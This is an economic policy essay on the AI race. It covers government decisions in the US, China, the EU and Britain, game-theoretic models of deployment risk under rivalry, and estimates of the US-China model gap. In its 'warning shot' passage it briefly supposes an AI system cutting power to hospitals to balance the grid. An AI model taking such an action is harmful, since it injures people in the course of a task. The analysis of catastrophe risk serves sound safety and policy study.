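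Fear of delay does not explain well why the government refused a safeguard here. A ban on two uses would not have postponed the others, and driving away one of the leading AI developers could leave the military with worse models. In court, the Pentagon's argument was about who controls a military system. The Pentagon may also have wanted to deter other suppliers from setting conditions, which could save time later. But it would have had reason to resist a supplier's veto even if the United States had no rival.

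### China's hurry and its rules

China has also pushed for rapid adoption. Its State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent of potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The White House economists suggest that China would have a motive even without a race, because its once rapid growth has slowed and AI could help restore it.

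China encourages fast adoption of AI, but it still reviews many AI services before they reach the public, which takes time. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content.

The checks are partly a means of political control, so China's leaders have a reason to keep them that has little to do with accidents. The 2023 rules also exempt research and systems that companies use only internally. That exemption covers AI that speeds up AI research, so the rules do little to slow the use whose returns are most likely to compound. Regulators softened the rules before they took effect. A draft required AI-generated content to be truthful, while the final version calls for providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy.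 Regulators may have made this change out of concern about growth, or just because the original standard was hard to meet.

### Europe's postponement

In July 2026, the European Union postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. Most of these requirements had been due to start in August 2026. They will now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

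When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it argued that the technical standards companies needed for compliance weren't ready. Companies had lobbied for a pause, and European leaders were worried about weak growth and American competition. These reasons would hold even if a lead in AI didn't compound. In February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had said that "global leadership is still up for grabs", which is a reason to join the race but also implies that those behind can still catch up.

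The EU therefore delayed a safeguard without claiming that an early lead would last, which shows that ordinary economic worries can be enough to cause a delay. The EU also didn't postpone its separate duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which had begun to apply in August 2025. Those models are the most likely to speed up AI research, so a government driven mainly by fear of missing that acceleration would have relaxed the rules for them first.

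### Britain's changes of course

In October 2023, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak warned of extreme risks from AI but promised "not to rush to regulate". Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety a few days later and set up an institute to test advanced models. In July 2024, the new Labour government announced plans for binding rules on the developers of the most powerful systems.

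Labour then put growth first, and its January 2025 plan called for faster use of AI across the economy. The next month, Britain declined to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The promised bill did not appear, and The Guardian reported that ministers were delaying it partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. Pressure from an ally is a simpler explanation than a belief that Britain could gain a lasting lead.

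By November 2026, Britain's emphasis had changed again. Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" in which nations would agree that humans must always keep control of it. Here expected compounding was an argument for caution, which fits the race models, because a state with little chance of winning gains little by taking risks and is still exposed to a disaster caused by others. But Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so his concern had not yet produced a binding safeguard.

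### The request to pause cryptography research

In late 2026, the US government asked AI companies to slow down. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likens the effort to "a secret regulatory regime" run by the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. According to the article's text, as reposted on the forum LessWrong (interstice, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government that their AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work.

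*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further research to stay with a small team that coordinated with the NSA. It is unclear whether all the companies complied. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to their findings. The LessWrong post also points to a claim that the NSA has privately "rejected or pulled back" some advanced models, which would be much stronger restraint than the government's public policy.

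Reading a rival's secrets first is a large military advantage, so a government that valued a lead above everything would have urged the companies on. But breaking encryption would also endanger the United States, whose banks and government agencies rely on it. Officials feared, too, that China could steal the work and catch up at once. Both risks make restraint more attractive in the race models, so the request for restraint is compatible with a belief in compounding returns elsewhere. The NSA may also have wanted to control the new capability rather than give it up, as its request for a small coordinating team suggests.

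The administration had responded to broader safety failures that autumn by relying on a voluntary accord, which Basu (2026) describes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as industry self-regulation. It intervened more directly when the danger was specific and threatened the state's own secrets. The amount of risk it accepts therefore seems to depend on the kind of harm as well as the expected gains.

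### The argument that there is no race

Arbel and Tokson think governments making these decisions misunderstand the AI race. The space race ended when someone reached the Moon, but AI has no comparable finish line. A country could win permanently only by disabling its rival, through conquest, destruction or a credible threat of annihilation. Even very advanced AI might not make that possible, because many of China's nuclear weapons are not connected to networks that an AI could attack.

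Arbel and Tokson expect leads in AI to be short, because knowledge spreads. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and revealed little about how it worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, so competitors knew where to direct their efforts. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, but those leads depend on factories and practical skills that are harder to copy.

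Governments can face pressure to hurry even if the AI race has no finish line. In Fudenberg and Tirole's adoption model, nobody wins outright, but each side moves early because a temporary lead has some value. The stronger part of the no-finish-line argument is that the lead would be too short to justify much danger. A government that accepted this would still compete, but it would weigh risks against benefits as it does for medicines or power plants.

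AI that improves itself is the hardest case for Arbel and Tokson. They argue that its growth would have to be exponential to create a durable lead, that technologies usually bring diminishing returns, and that hardware and electricity would become the main limits. They also expect competitors to catch up soon after their own systems begin improving themselves. But in Gan's two-country model, the gap in capability widens even when the lag in months stays the same, so self-improvement alone may not be enough for competitors to catch up. Arbel and Tokson's argument therefore depends on how quickly the follower can copy the leader or how soon the leader runs into limits.

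Arbel and Tokson also suspect that talk of a race gives AI laboratories an excuse to neglect safety. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that laboratories spend tens to hundreds of times as much on making AI powerful as on making it safe. Policymakers avoid ordinary regulation because they think it would hold back only American firms, so Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose tax credits for safety research instead. The credits would cost public money but would not force companies to wait. A government that rejected them could not cite fear of losing time as its reason for accepting the risk.

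## Race models in which one side's disaster strikes both

A government that fears its rival still has a reason to delay deploying an AI system if a failure would harm only its own country. Economists disagree about whether the danger is still a reason to wait when a failure on either side would harm both. In one recent model, rivals deploy just as early when the shared disaster is ten times as large, but in two others a large enough danger ends the race.

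### Waiting for news with a rival present

In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, Weeds (2002) models two firms that can each invest in a research project and compete for one patent. The patent's value rises and falls unpredictably, and a firm can't recover its investment. Even if the project would already make a profit on average, the firm may do better to wait, because it can still stay out if the value falls. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open "option value".

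Suppose a project costs 10, each firm that invests has a hazard rate of success of 5 percent a year, and the discount rate is 5 percent. A firm without a rival would break even on average by investing when the patent was worth 20. With Weeds's formulas, the firms invest once the patent reaches these values:

| Yearly volatility of the patent's value | One firm alone | First of two firms, if they rush | Two firms, if both hold back |
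|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37 | 24 | not sustainable |
| 50% | 85 | 42 | 128 |

At the lower volatility, rivalry removes most of the reason to wait. At the higher one, each firm may rush because it expects the other to, or both may hold back for longer than a firm without a rival would. They can hold back because investing first starts a race, in which the rival could lose the patent at any moment, has less to gain by waiting, and soon invests too. Weeds finds that joint delay is easier to sustain when the prize is more uncertain or research takes longer to succeed. Two governments unsure what AI is worth might also hold back, if each expects its own launch to hasten the other's.

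Weeds's firms can lose only the money they invest, so the model has no disaster that could also strike a firm that waited.

### How a shared disaster cancels out

The rule for accepted risk drawn from the adoption models assumes that a follower is safe from the leader's failure. Tan, in the paper released in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, drops that assumption. Let $V$ be the total value of a system that works, $S$ the follower's share of it, $I$ the cost of deploying and $p$ the chance of failure. A failure costs each state $D$, whichever of them deployed. The payoffs from going first and second are

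$$L=(1-p)(1-S)V-pD-I,\qquad F=(1-p)SV-pD.$$

The expected loss $pD$ appears in both, so it drops out when a state compares them. Going first is better as long as

$$p<1-\frac{I}{(1-2S)V}.$$

If the winner takes the whole prize of 100 and deployment costs 10, a state accepts a risk of up to 90 percent rather than come second. That limit is the same whether a disaster would cost the state 500 or 5,000. If a disaster harmed only the state that deployed, that state would accept a risk of up to 15 percent for a disaster costing 500 and under 2 percent for one costing 5,000.

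The cancellation requires each state to lose as much from its rival's failure as from its own and to think both failures equally likely, but one state can lose more than the other.

Belief in compounding still matters because it determines the follower's share. If both states expect growth of 50 percent a year, the accepted risk is 59 percent when they think the follower will stay one year behind and 78 percent when they think it will stay two years behind.

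Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that refrains from striking first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to refrain. A Lowy Institute article applies the argument to Washington and Beijing and concludes that both will treat the risk of ruin as a "cost of doing business". It assumes that whoever comes second loses its sovereignty, which is the most extreme form of the belief that AI's returns compound.

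### Deploying at an expected loss

If the risk in this example is 20 percent and a disaster costs each state 500, going first is worth −30 and going second −100. A state that expects its rival to deploy therefore goes first, even at an expected loss. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". Here, going first is better than going second if the prize exceeds 12.5, but it has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 137.5, so the region lies between those values. Doubling the harm raises the upper limit to 262.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a more harmful disaster widens the range of prizes for which states deploy at an expected loss.

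Rivalry can also remove the states' option of testing for longer. The next table uses Tan's testing formula with safety research at a rate of 1 a year, a prize of 100 and a harm of 500.

| Time of first deployment | Risk of disaster | Value of going first | Value of going second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5½ weeks | 90% | −450 | −450 |
| 6 months | 61% | −274 | −303 |
| 1 year | 37% | −131 | −184 |
| 2 years | 14% | 9 | −68 |
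| 4 years | 2% | 79 | −9 |

Both states would be better off if one of them deployed after four years. But each tries to preempt the other, as in the adoption models, so deployment moves earlier until going first is no better than going second. That happens after five and a half weeks, when the risk is 90 percent. If a failure harmed only the state that deployed, deployment would come after about 23 months, when the risk is 15 percent.

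This unravelling depends on both sides expecting that someone will eventually find deployment worthwhile. If testing could never reduce the risk below 20 percent, a state that trusted its rival to wait would get −30 by deploying and 0 by waiting, so it would wait.

### Believing the other side is more careless

A state may think its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose it estimates a 20 percent chance that its own system would cause a disaster and a 30 percent chance that its rival's would, and it values the harm at 500. By its estimate, going first reduces its expected harm by 50. That exceeds the deployment cost of 10, so it would want to go first even if the system produced nothing of value. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the disaster, so the government most worried about AI can be the most eager to deploy first.

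The incentive reverses for a state that thinks it is more careless than its rival. With the two risks swapped, it would go first only for a prize above 86. Both governments can believe they are the safer one, though at most one can be right, and each knows more about its own precautions than about its rival's.

Tan also uses the cancellation to argue that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that shows how dangerous AI is, would not slow the race. Examples include a trading system that causes a market crash and a system that cuts power to hospitals to balance the electricity grid. Such an accident would raise the saviour premium and governments' estimates of $D$, but $D$ drops out of the comparison. Even if the accident doubled their estimate of the risk from 20 to 40 percent, going first would still beat going second for any prize above 17.

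The claim follows from the model, and Tan offers no historical evidence for it. Tan's calculation also does not account for the possibility that an accident might convince each government that the other has become more cautious. Tan accepts that a serious accident could help if it led governments to change the payoffs themselves.

### Liability and a shared prize

The two states together gain from deployment only if the expected prize exceeds their combined expected losses plus the deployment cost. At a risk of 20 percent and a harm of 500 each, the prize must exceed 262.5. Even a state that deployed only when its own expected payoff was positive would therefore deploy too early, because it would ignore its rival's losses.

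Tan's first remedy is a penalty that only the deploying state pays, so it doesn't cancel out when a state compares going first with going second. If the deployer owes $2D$ after a failure, or 1,000 here, going first beats going second only for prizes above 262.5, which is also the threshold above which deployment benefits the two states jointly. The penalty doesn't stop states from deploying at an expected loss to themselves. At a prize of 300, the leader expects −70 and the follower −100, so each still wants to be first. But the two states together gain from deployment at that prize if the penalty goes to neither of them and the calculation leaves it out as a transfer.

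A state can't pay a fine after a catastrophe that destroys it, so Tan proposes that the state deposit the money in advance and lose it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. Because this penalty is certain, it can be smaller than the fine. Here, losing a deposit of 200 would have the same effect as a fine of 1,000 that the state pays one time in five.

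Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and sees the remedy as most useful for accidents that countries would survive. Smaller deposits would still raise the prize needed to make going first attractive. A government could hold companies' deposits, but two rival governments would need a third party that both trusted with very large sums. A state that expected lasting dominance might also accept losing its deposit.

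The other remedy is to give the follower a share of the prize. The share at which states deploy only when it is in their joint interest is

$$S^*=\frac{pD}{I+2pD},$$

or 48 percent in the example. Unlike the penalty, this also ends deployment at an expected loss, because the leader's own payoff becomes positive at the same prize of 262.5. A smaller disaster requires less sharing. If the harm is 50 instead of 500, a third of the prize is enough.

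With 48 percent of the total, the follower gets 91 percent as much as the leader. If capability grows by 50 percent a year, a follower about ten weeks behind would be in the same relative position without any agreement. An equal split would remove the advantage of going first. Tan treats sharing as something a treaty could arrange, but the calculation also shows that much depends on how far behind governments expect the loser to be.

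### A race that ends when danger outgrows the gains

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that improve their technology at the same steady speed until each decides to stop for good. A disaster would permanently end both firms' income, but only development can cause one, so the danger ends once both have stopped.

A firm near the point of stopping compares two rates. Suppose it earns 10 a year and discounts at 5 percent, so its future income is worth 200. A further step that raises income by 8 percent adds 16. If the step carries a 3 percent chance of disaster, it costs 6 in expected losses, so the firm continues. If the chance of disaster were 10 percent, the step would cost 20 and the firm would stop. With $u$ for the firm's income, $x$ for its own technology and $\lambda$ for the hazard rate, it continues as long as

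$$\frac{\partial \ln u}{\partial x}>\lambda.$$

The left-hand side is the proportional growth of the firm's own payoff when its rival stands still. Doubling the firm's income would double both the gain and the loss, so the size of the prize cancels out while the hazard remains. In Tan's comparison, the size of the disaster cancels out.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, income grows at a rate $b$ as a firm advances, and the firm's share of the market depends on its position relative to its rival. The strength of that second effect is $c$. When the two are level, a small advance raises a firm's income at a rate of $b+c/2$, because each already has half the market. This is therefore the highest hazard they accept. If the hazard starts at $\lambda_0$ and grows at a rate $\kappa$, development goes no further than

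$$T=\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{b+c/2}{\lambda_0}.$$

Fudenberg and Koh also prove a lower limit, the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. The table uses an initial hazard of 0.2 that grows at a rate of 0.4. Its last column shows the total danger over the development period.

| Own growth $b$ | Reward for position $c$ | Development stops at | Hazard accepted | Total risk of disaster |
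|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 22% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.9 to 3.5 | 0.43 to 0.8 | 44 to 78% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 63% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2.9 to 4.3 | 0.65 to 1.1 | 68 to 89% |

Faster growth raises the accepted risk even when being ahead brings no reward. Rivalry raises it further, and most when growth is slow. When $b$ is 0.3 and $c$ is 1, the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate reaches the upper limit, so these firms stop, but only after running a 78 percent risk of disaster.

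Neither firm goes past the upper limit because each can see the other stop. Beyond that limit, if one firm stops, the other will want to stop too, so the first loses nothing by moving first. If the hazard were 0.8 or higher from the start, neither firm would begin.

### Replacing the firms with states

In the same example, a government that values its citizens' lives as well as income accepts less risk. In Jones's model of growth and extinction risk, a year of life in the United States is worth about six years of consumption, so raising consumption by 1 percent improves life by only about a sixth of 1 percent. Dividing the firms' growth rate of 0.8 by six gives 0.13, which is below the starting hazard of 0.2. Two such governments would therefore not start, although the two firms would run a 78 percent risk.

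If governments also want to be ahead for security, the reward for position counts in full and only the income growth is divided by six. The accepted hazard is then 0.55, and the total risk up to that limit is 58 percent. In this example, nearly all the accepted risk comes from the value governments place on being ahead.

### When safety advances at its own pace

In Fudenberg and Koh's September 2026 model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down, pause and restart. Capability can advance at any speed from 0 to 1, while the safe level of capability advances at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. Both firms face a hazard whenever the more capable system exceeds the safe level.

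Here $\alpha$ is the growth that a side gets from its own progress, and $\beta$ is the rate at which its rival's progress reduces its payoff. The two sides can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does. If they race together, each side's payoff grows at $\alpha-\beta$ under a hazard $\lambda$. If they pace together, it grows at $g(\alpha-\beta)$ with no hazard. Pacing is therefore better for both if

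$$\lambda>(1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

Even two sides that trusted each other would race below that level, and they may still race above it because each may expect the other to. A leader that slows to the pace of safety gives up growth of $(1-g)\alpha$, but it can escape the danger for a time even if its rival keeps racing. Once the hazard exceeds $(1-g)\alpha$, slowing down for a while is worthwhile even against such a rival, so unconditional racing by both is no longer an equilibrium.

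| Case | Only racing if hazard is below | Only pacing if hazard is above | Outcome at a hazard of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, $g=0.5$ | 0.5 | 1.0 | Either |
| Own growth $\alpha$ rises to 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Racing |
| Harm from rival $\beta$ rises to 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 | Either |
| Safety speed $g$ rises to 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Pacing |

In the first case, with a discount rate of 3 per unit of time, pacing is worth 0.40 to each side for every unit of its current income, and racing is worth 0.345. The two sides could still end up racing. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused, answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Their answers fit a situation where the outcome depends on what each expects of the others.

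A belief in faster general growth can rule out pacing, as the second row shows. Greater harm from a rival's progress leaves the upper cutoff unchanged but makes pacing possible at lower hazards, because two sides whose advances mostly cancel out gain little by racing together. A government that wants AI for prosperity may therefore be harder to slow down than one that only wants to avoid falling behind, provided that both sides see the danger and can see each other's progress.

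Faster safety progress favours pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas Stafford and colleagues found that safety research can tempt states to deploy riskier systems. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh assume that capability poses no risk while it stays below the level of safety, whereas in Stafford and colleagues' example, research made a dangerous option less dangerous but not safe.

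A long period of racing can also leave both sides without a reason to pause. With a constant hazard of 0.9 in the first case, two evenly matched rivals will pause only if safety can catch up with capability within about 0.12 units of time, or six weeks if the unit is a year. If catching up would take longer, pausing gives up too much income while the danger continues, so they keep racing. The limit is especially tight here because the case assumes heavy discounting.

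### Whether the rival would go ahead anyway

The models differ in what happens when one side holds back.

| | Tan | Fudenberg and Koh, July | Fudenberg and Koh, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of danger | Deploying a system | Developing a better one | Capability beyond the safe level |
| Rival's response to restraint | Deploys and takes the prize | Sees it, and stops if the danger is high enough | Sees it, and may pace or race |
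| Effect of waiting on danger | Testing reduces it | It ends once both stop | It falls as safety catches up |
| Effect of greater danger | No change in who wants to be first | Both stop earlier | Pacing becomes possible, then racing ends |

Tan compares going first with going second, and so leaves out the possibility that neither side deploys. Tan defends this by treating the rival's acceleration as given once a race is under way, unlike the RAND game, in which states choose whether to start one. But a government usually isn't certain what its rival will do. Let $q$ be the chance that the rival deploys if the state waits. If nobody deploys, each state gets zero, and if somebody does, the winner takes the whole prize. A state then deploys first only if

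$$q>1-\frac{(1-p)V-I}{pD}.$$

At a 20 percent risk and a deployment cost of 10, a state needs to think its rival at least this likely to deploy:

| Harm to each state | Prize of 50 | Prize of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 70% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 65% |
| 5,000 | 97% | 93% |

Danger deters a state that has any real doubt about its rival, and the larger the disaster, the more certain the state must be to justify deploying. Tan's result is the case in which $q$ is 100 percent. Compounding has the opposite effect, because a larger prize can justify deploying on a weaker suspicion.

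Restraint is also more attractive if it gives both sides time to make the system safer. Suppose two states that both wait can test until the risk falls to 2 percent, and each then has an equal chance of deploying first. Waiting together is then worth 34 to each instead of zero. With a harm of 500 and a prize of 100, a state would deploy early only if it thought its rival was at least 48 percent likely to do so, up from 30 percent. In Tan's own calculation, testing lowers the risk just as much, but a state that keeps testing can't benefit because its rival ends the contest first.

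In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a state that is seen to stop racing can give its rival a reason to stop too. But if the rival learns of the stop only after a long delay, racing until disaster can again be an equilibrium, even though the danger is the same. Fudenberg and Koh therefore disagree with Tan more about whether one state's restraint can change the other's behaviour than about how much states fear a catastrophe.

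It also matters whether the danger comes from developing a system or from deploying it. Two countries that stop developing AI still have the systems they were using, so they give up only future growth. A country that holds back a finished system gives up all its benefits and can lose the prize as soon as its rival launches. Tan's assumptions better fit the decision whether to deploy a finished system, while Fudenberg and Koh's July model fits the earlier decision whether to build it. Restraint could therefore be workable for a government before it builds a system but not once the system is finished.

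In Roussel and colleagues' game, pausing can be worthwhile for a state even if its rival races, because the state that pauses may still win with a safer system. They also argue that fear of losing control of AI is rising, and cite polling in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The polling came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until those conditions are met, though Roussel and colleagues say a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports the finding. The polling measures the public's views, which governments may not share.

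A change in that fear could have a large effect or none, depending on what governments expect of each other. Suppose the prize is 100 and the harm is 1,000. If each of two governments thinks the other is 60 percent likely to deploy, both will wait. If each raises its estimate to 70 percent, both will try to deploy first, even though the technology and the danger are the same.

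## How spillovers and easy catch-up change the race

Going first is worth less if the rival can soon learn what the leader knows. But these spillovers can also make a race more dangerous, so their overall effect depends on what kind of knowledge spreads and how quickly.

### Three reasons to hurry

Gan's model of three AI laboratories separates their reasons for hurrying. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Using more shortens the takeoff period but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three.

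A month of delay costs a laboratory 0.25 percent of its expected payoff through discounting and 2.5 percent through a lower chance of winning the commercial prize, or 2.75 percent in total. In return, everyone is safer. But when one laboratory delays alone, the hazard falls by only a third as much as when all three delay, and the laboratory ignores the benefit to the other two. It therefore delays only if a month's delay by all three would cut the cumulative hazard by at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. Gan calls this the laboratory's hurdle and splits it into three parts:

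$$\underbrace{r}_{\text{discounting}}+\underbrace{(N-1)r}_{\text{harm to others}}+\underbrace{\kappa(N-1)\pi}_{\text{contest}}=0.25+0.50+7.5.$$

Here $r$ is the monthly discount rate in percent, $N$ is the number of laboratories, $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's value (one half), and $\kappa$ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning (7.5 percent). If a common rule sets one pace for every laboratory, none gets ahead, so the contest no longer affects the hurdle. The calculation also includes all the harm, and the hurdle is then just 0.25 percent.

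| What drives the laboratories | Hurdle per month | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three reasons | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
| Discounting and the contest | 2.75% | 37 months | 33% |
| Discounting and harm to others | 0.75% | 55 months | 12% |
| Discounting only (common rule) | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest's share of the risk depends on which reason to hurry Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction that a common rule achieves. If the laboratories first take full account of the harm to others, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then provides the remaining 39 percent of the reduction. The order matters because ignoring harm to others triples the effect of every other reason to hurry. Averaged over the two orders, the contest's share is 65 percent, or 44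 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

These numbers describe a hypothetical scenario. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research. If the takeoff period were shorter than about 13 months, or the risk at full speed were below about 12 percent, laboratories would not choose to spend half on research, however strong the contest.

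A belief that leads compound would strengthen the contest. In the baseline, a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against each rival by 2.5. Doubling $\kappa$ would shorten the takeoff period to 14.6 months and raise the risk to 81 percent, while halving it would result in a takeoff period of 29 months and a risk of 49 percent. If the rivals were two states, each would ignore half of the shared danger instead of two thirds. This would lower the hurdle, but security fears could strengthen the contest.

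### Publishing every finding

If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, all three would work from the same knowledge and reach each milestone together, so none could improve its odds by hurrying. Extra research by one laboratory would bring progress forward by only a third as much as extra research by all three. Its gain from hurrying and the danger it added would shrink in the same proportion, so it would weigh gain against danger as a common rule does. In the model, full publication therefore slows the laboratories to the 69-month pace without anyone ordering it.

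In practice, laboratories do not share all their research immediately. A laboratory that delays publication by six months could use the time to get ahead, and a six-month head start would multiply its odds of beating each rival by about 1.6. Laboratories also keep some research private. A developer can release an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, without revealing how it was made.

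Published findings also reach foreign rivals, an effect that Gan leaves out of this model. A government could order its own laboratories to publish, but it couldn't make a rival state do the same. Publication might therefore ease the race between domestic laboratories but shrink the country's lead over foreign rivals.

### How long a follower takes to catch up

In Gan's model of two countries, knowledge spreads gradually. The follower advances through its own research at a speed $a$, and each month it also closes a share $d$ of the gap by learning from the leader, a process called diffusion. If the leader stops when the gap is $G_0$, the gap shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly, because less remains to be learned. Adding up the time for each small part of the gap gives the catch-up time:

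$$T=\frac{\ln(1+u)}{d},\qquad u=\frac{dG_0}{a}.$$

The ratio $u$ compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops.

Suppose the leader is 100 units ahead and the follower advances 16.7 units a month, so it is six months behind. If 13.3 of those units come from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research, $u$ is 3.9 and the catch-up time is 12 months, with the first half of the gap closed in about four. A leader with a six-month lead could therefore pause for a year before the follower caught up. The six- and twelve-month figures come from the AI Futures Project. Gan worked backwards from them to estimate that diffusion supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress, so that share is inferred rather than measured. With an eight-month lead and the same catch-up time, it would be 58 percent.

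A leader that slows down keeps its lead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the example, this threshold is 3.4 units a month, a fifth of the leader's former speed. If the leader moves more slowly than that and both programmes continue, the follower eventually overtakes it. At half its former speed, the leader would stay ahead, but the gap would shrink towards 37 units, and the leader could then pause for only about seven months.

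Diffusion also limits how many months a follower can fall behind. If the leader moves at a steady speed, the gap settles at the size where the follower advances just as fast. The lag is then less than $1/d$ months, or 7.5 months in the example, however fast the leader goes. If the leader doubled its speed, the lag would grow only from 6 to 6.8 months, although the gap in capability would grow from 100 units to 225. So a government that expects AI to speed up its research can expect a larger lead in capability without a much longer lead in time. This assumes that the follower can keep learning at the same rate, which it might not if the leader became more secretive.

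Staying ahead of a foreign follower requires more spending on research than the safest domestic policy allows. Under Gan's common rule, laboratories spend only 0.06 percent of their computing power on research, and a foreign follower would overtake them after about 14 months. In the full version of the two-country model, where research accelerates, a leader needs to spend about 0.86 percent to stay ahead indefinitely. Among the constant shares that keep the lead, 2.5 percent gives the best discounted chance of survival. At that share, the global risk of catastrophe is 57 percent, more than half of it from the follower's system, compared with 80 percent if both countries race.

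Some safety rules can increase the global risk. If the leader had no rival, a ceiling on the monthly hazard would lower its risk from 75 to 65 percent. If a follower is racing, the same ceiling raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent, because it slows the leader late in the takeoff period and gives the follower time to reach the most dangerous levels of capability too.

### The gap between the United States and China

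On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, ranging from 4 to 14 months. In April 2026, the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026), whereas DeepSeek's own results implied about two months.

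The choice of tests explains much of the difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one mathematics contest, but they scored 44 and 78 percent, respectively, on a private test of translating software into other programming languages. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes its estimate more credible than one based on tests that a developer selected.

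In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), the model beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of software that users see). But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind in hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

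Other reports give the gap as a percentage of performance:

- Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites a Stanford estimate of 2.7 percent in April.
- ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June, down from 10 to 15 percent over the previous year.
- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state-run newspaper, gives about 3 percent in October.

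A small gap in test scores can mean a long lag, since scores bunch together on tests that every leading model nearly solves. The blogger scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model eight months behind the leader can handle tasks only a quarter as long.

Open-weight models have been closer to the frontier, and many of the best ones are Chinese. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. But the average gap in scores was similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the lag in months depends heavily on which models are compared.

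The most recent reports differ on whether Chinese models are keeping up. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee describes an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In September, an American developer said this model could build complete hacking tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A week after the House report, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

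The next table applies the earlier formula for accepted risk to these lags, assuming that capability grows by 50 percent a year and that a failure harms only the side that deployed.

| Source | What it compares | Lag | Accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 months | 8% |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, 2026 | 4 months | 15% |
| House Homeland Security Committee | Hacking ability, September 2026 | 5 months | 19% |
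| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months | 25% |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, government tests | 8 months | 28% |
| Ahmed | Possible future gap | 9 months | 31% |

A government could therefore justify more than three times as much risk by trusting one measurement over another. Most of these comparisons cover only released models, so they may miss a larger gap between the systems companies use internally.

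### Copying from outputs and restricting chips

Developers can train a model on the answers of a better one, a practice called distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. It concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation. Because these companies also do their own research, it is harder to establish how much distillation contributed than to establish that it happened.

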